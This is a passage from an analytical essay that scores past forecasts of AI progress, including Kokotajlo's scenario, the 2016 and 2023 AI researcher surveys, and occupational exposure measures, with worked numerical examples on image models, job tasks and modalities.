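In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but disputed the larger claim that AI had mastered composition, the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. Alexander's own article contains some evidence for Marcus's view. GPT-4o still made mistakes when Alexander asked it for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person trying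 to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

The result is strong evidence against Vitor's prediction, because image models passed the test without anything close to general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about composition in general, because the test used only five scenes with three or four details each, and a model that passes it might still fail on scenes with eight details.

### A story about 2026

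In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, took the riskier approach of writing a history of the next five years, using each year as the starting point for the next. In his scenario for 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge multimodal transformers about the size of GPT-3, trained on images, video and perhaps sound. In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts. In 2026, the same methods produce useful assistants, along with companions that play video games with people and chat about the game.

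*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for the years up to 2024. Its rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The fully right share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The grader found the technical predictions generally more accurate than those about society, but spent only about an hour on the judgments.

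Few of the 35 predictions were about types of data, so those need separate scoring. The multimodal transformers arrived, but later than in the story. DeepMind came closest in 2022 with Flamingo, which had 80 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images, in March 2023, and Google released its first Gemini models that December. Meta did not release a large language model that accepted images until 2024. Kokotajlo was right about the direction but one to two years early for most of the companies.

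He expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy later than it did. *Introducing AI 2027* points out that this first happened in late 2022. He was also too pessimistic about self-driving cars. In his forecast for 2023, they do not seem to be coming soon, but that year Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Kokotajlo reviewed the story in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He thinks he was right that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant, but partly for the wrong reason. He had expected developers to turn language models into agents by training them on games, but they trained them on maths, coding and web research problems instead. The companions that play video games did not become a major product either, which he attributes to cost. Most games are visual and many run in real time,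 so a model has to process many image tokens, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

A rough calculation supports him. At 24 frames a second and 196 tokens a frame, an hour of play comes to about 17 million tokens, compared with about 12,000 for the transcript of an hour's conversation. A model may be able to take in a type of data long before anyone can afford to run it on that data. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more of this arithmetic.

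### What AI researchers expected

Surveys give more forecasts to score, so luck affects the results less. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported asking researchers in mid-2016 when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Of the 352 respondents, only a few dozen were asked about each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to.

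The table groups ten of the tasks by what the system has to produce. The forecast is the year by which the researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance of the task being achieved. The last column lists the first public system that plausibly met the task's description, though identifying that system sometimes requires judgment.

| Output | Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Python code for a simple algorithm | 2024 | 2021, OpenAI's Codex |
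| Text | A school history essay that earns a high mark | 2026 | 2022, ChatGPT |
| Text | Matching the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2050 | Late 2025 |
| Text from sound | Transcribing varied accents in noise | 2024 | About 2022, Whisper |
| Sound | A complete song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Not due yet |
| Game moves | Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019, Pluribus |
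| Game moves | Beating professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, Agent57, on the 57 standard games |
| Game moves | Beating the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Missed |
| Movement | Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed |
| Movement | Assembling any LEGO set | 2024 | Missed |

All three text tasks came earlier than forecast, the Putnam by about 24 years, while both tasks that involve handling objects came late. Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes in October 2024, two years after the forecast date, and the robot was still slower than a person.

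Forecasts about games have had mixed results, and the one about StarCraft is hard to judge. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in 2019, but it did not reliably beat the very best, and DeepMind then moved on to other problems. The survey specified that the system should play from a video of the screen, whereas AlphaStar received lists of units and their positions directly from the game, so even a clear victory would not have shown whether AI could do the task from video.

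Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 of the survey's tasks in early 2023. He judged that AI had met 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and that the surveyed researchers had expected about 9. Text and code had progressed faster than forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For example, Steinhardt's 40% will score 0.36 if a model can assemble the Ferrari in 2030 and 0.16 if none can. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19, which Levermore later revised to 0.21 after changing his mind about two tasks. Moving all their dates 50% further away, or a third closer, worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

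Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. But someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and answered 31% every time, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers had a good sense of the overall pace, which is an achievement, since nobody in 2016 knew how many tasks would be achieved. But their score gives little evidence that they could tell which tasks would be achieved first. Levermore's method may be slightly unfair to them, because he rounded most probabilities down.

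The answers also depended on the wording. The typical researcher said ten years when asked how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song, but 27.5% when asked for the chance that it would happen within ten years.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a much larger repeat of the survey, run in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers and 39 tasks. Most predicted dates had moved earlier since the previous year, before ChatGPT was released, but for 15 of the 18 tasks the paper compares with 2016, they had moved later.

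The survey method may be part of the reason. The surveys kept old tasks even if AI could already do them, and fitted each person's answers with a curve that starts at the present, so those tasks still received future dates. In a comment on the forum version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, one reader complained that ChatGPT could do several tasks a few months after the 2022 survey had put them about five years away.

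The 2023 survey added seven tasks, mostly in software and research. Researchers gave even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments, or download and fine-tune a language model, from a short instruction. Well before then, coding agents could do both. The researchers expected only six tasks in the survey to take more than ten years, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics without further human input. By the end of 2026, AI had solved comparably famous problems, though with varying amounts of human guidance. As in 2016, the forecasts were too cautious about work done in text and code.

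### From types of data to jobs

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that they would do so at every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap may come from the wording of the questions, or researchers may think that jobs involve something that lists of tasks leave out. Economists who forecast AI's effect on jobs have mostly worked from lists of tasks or abilities.

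In 2021 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from ten applications of AI, including image recognition, image generation, speech recognition, translation and language modelling. They asked online workers whether each application could help with each of 52 human abilities, such as near vision or written expression. The abilities come from O*NET, a US government database that also rates how much each occupation needs them. The exposure of an occupation k is then a weighted average:

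exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Aⱼ is the link between AI and ability j, Lⱼₖ is the level of that ability the occupation requires, and Iⱼₖ is its importance.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method turns a type of data into a forecast about a job. Suppose that valuing damage to cars for an insurance company needs only two abilities, each weighted by its level times its importance. Near vision has a level of 4 and an importance of 4, so its weight is 16. Written expression has a level of 4 and an importance of 3, so its weight is 12. If image recognition has a link of 0.8 to near vision and 0.1 to written expression, the job's exposure to image recognition is (0.8 × 16 + 0.1 × 12)/28 = 0.5. If language modelling has links of 0.1 and 0.9 to the same two abilities, the job's exposure to it is (0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 12)/28 = 0.44.

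The method's weakness is that a link records only whether an application is relevant to an ability, so the score would be the same even if the model misread half the photographs. The method also rates manual work as safe partly because none of the ten applications was robotics.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks directly. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI. A task was exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person with no loss of quality. People and GPT-4 gave each task one of these labels:

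- **E0:** no such saving.
- **E1:** a language model alone is enough.
- **E2:** the saving needs extra software built around the model.
- **E3:** the saving needs the ability to take in or create images.

Here is the car damage job again, with five invented tasks. Core tasks count double, as they did in the study.

| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Write the damage report | 2 | E1 |
| Estimate repairs from photographs | 2 | E3 |
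| Inspect the car in person | 2 | E0 |
| Look up the prices of parts | 1 | E2 |
| Agree a price with the garage | 1 | E0 |

The weights add to 8. The lowest of the study's three measures, α, counts only E1 tasks, which gives 2/8 = 0.25. The highest, ζ, also counts tasks that need software or images, which gives 5/8 = 0.63. The middle one, β, counts those additional tasks at half weight, which gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.44. If the model could not handle pictures, estimating repairs from photographs would become E0, and β would fall to 0.31 and ζ to 0.38. Images account for 0.13 of this job's β score of 0.44.

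Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 with E2 in all their analyses, so the same subtraction can't be done with their published totals to find how much work across the whole economy depended on models learning to handle images. They found that a language model alone would greatly speed up about 15% of tasks, and that adding both software and images raised this to between 47% and 56%.

The ratings were also less consistent than they look. People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time about which tasks a language model alone would speed up. But each put only about 15% of tasks in that group, and two raters who each picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22, though it was 0.59 for β, the researchers' main measure.

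Later studies compared the ratings with what people do with AI. In 2025 Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft classified 200,000 conversations with its Copilot chatbot by work activity. The occupations whose work appeared most often and most successfully were largely those with high exposure ratings (a correlation of about 0.73). In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic reported that 97% of the work-related Claude use they measured was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed. But actual use covered only 33% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, where 94% were rated as exposed.

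The ratings are therefore good at identifying tasks where people won't use a chatbot, but much less informative about how soon people will use one for other tasks. These studies are also an easy test of the ratings, because most chatbot conversations are in text, where the ratings should work best. The studies provide little evidence on whether jobs that involve many photographs changed once models could take photographs as input.

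Evidence on employment is less clear. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark through 2024. Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, so it was not a forecast of job losses.

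Geoffrey Hinton overlooked that distinction in 2016 when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Companies have since won US authorisation for over a thousand AI radiology products, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and carry out procedures. Cheaper reading can also increase the demand for scans.

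### Does a new modality bring the tasks that need it?

Controlling a computer through its screen is one of the best examples in support of the assumption. The first version of Claude with this ability, released in October 2024, completed 14.9% of the short tasks in OSWorld. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 85% on a corrected version of the test. Models therefore became competent at short tasks less than two years after the input and output became available. The image bet took three years, starting from a model that could already draw every object in the prompts.

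One objection is that the delay varies too much for the assumption to be useful. ALVINN was steering a van in 1988, but the public could not book a driverless taxi until Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, 32 years later. Someone who forecast driverless taxis from ALVINN's inputs and outputs would have been right that they would come, but the forecast would not have helped predict when. ALVINN was a tiny network, though, and delays since then seem to have become much shorter for work on a screen. This is less clear for robots, which could take in pictures and move their arms long before they could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

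Another difficulty is that most valuable tasks need many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete all ten steps of a task only 60% of the time. A model that accepts photographs, email and spreadsheets may therefore still fail to complete an expense claim that uses all three. Models can recover from errors if they notice them, so the calculation is too pessimistic for work that is easy to check. For example, a model can find errors in code by running tests, but it has no similar test for a badly proportioned logo.

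The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model does a task without the modality it seems to need. A language model can answer a phone call if another program transcribes the speech, and GPT-6 Astra controls robot arms by writing ordinary numbers. Forecasters who ruled out such tasks because a model worked only in text would have been wrong. A missing modality is a good reason to doubt a model's ability only when converting the input or output to text loses something the task needs, such as tone of voice or exact positions.

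The type of data does not explain all the differences among the forecasts in this section. Essays and theorems are both text, yet researchers in 2016 expected AI to write good school essays more than thirty years before it produced publishable theorems. The two abilities actually arrived within a few years of each other. The tasks that AI achieved earliest relative to the forecasts mostly had plentiful examples or answers that a program could check, and they could be attempted quickly. Laundry and LEGO had none of these advantages, since a robot has to make each attempt in real time with real objects.

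That explanation fits the results well, but it is easy to find one that does once the results are in. The 2023 survey offers a fairer test. Researchers predicted that AI was more than ten years away from both replicating a published machine learning study and wiring a new house. Replicating the study requires only text and code, and the results can be compared with the originals. Wiring the house requires a robot to do manual work in an unfamiliar building, where a mistake could start a fire. If easy attempts and automatic checking matter as much as they seem to, AI should be able to replicate the study many years before it can wire the house.
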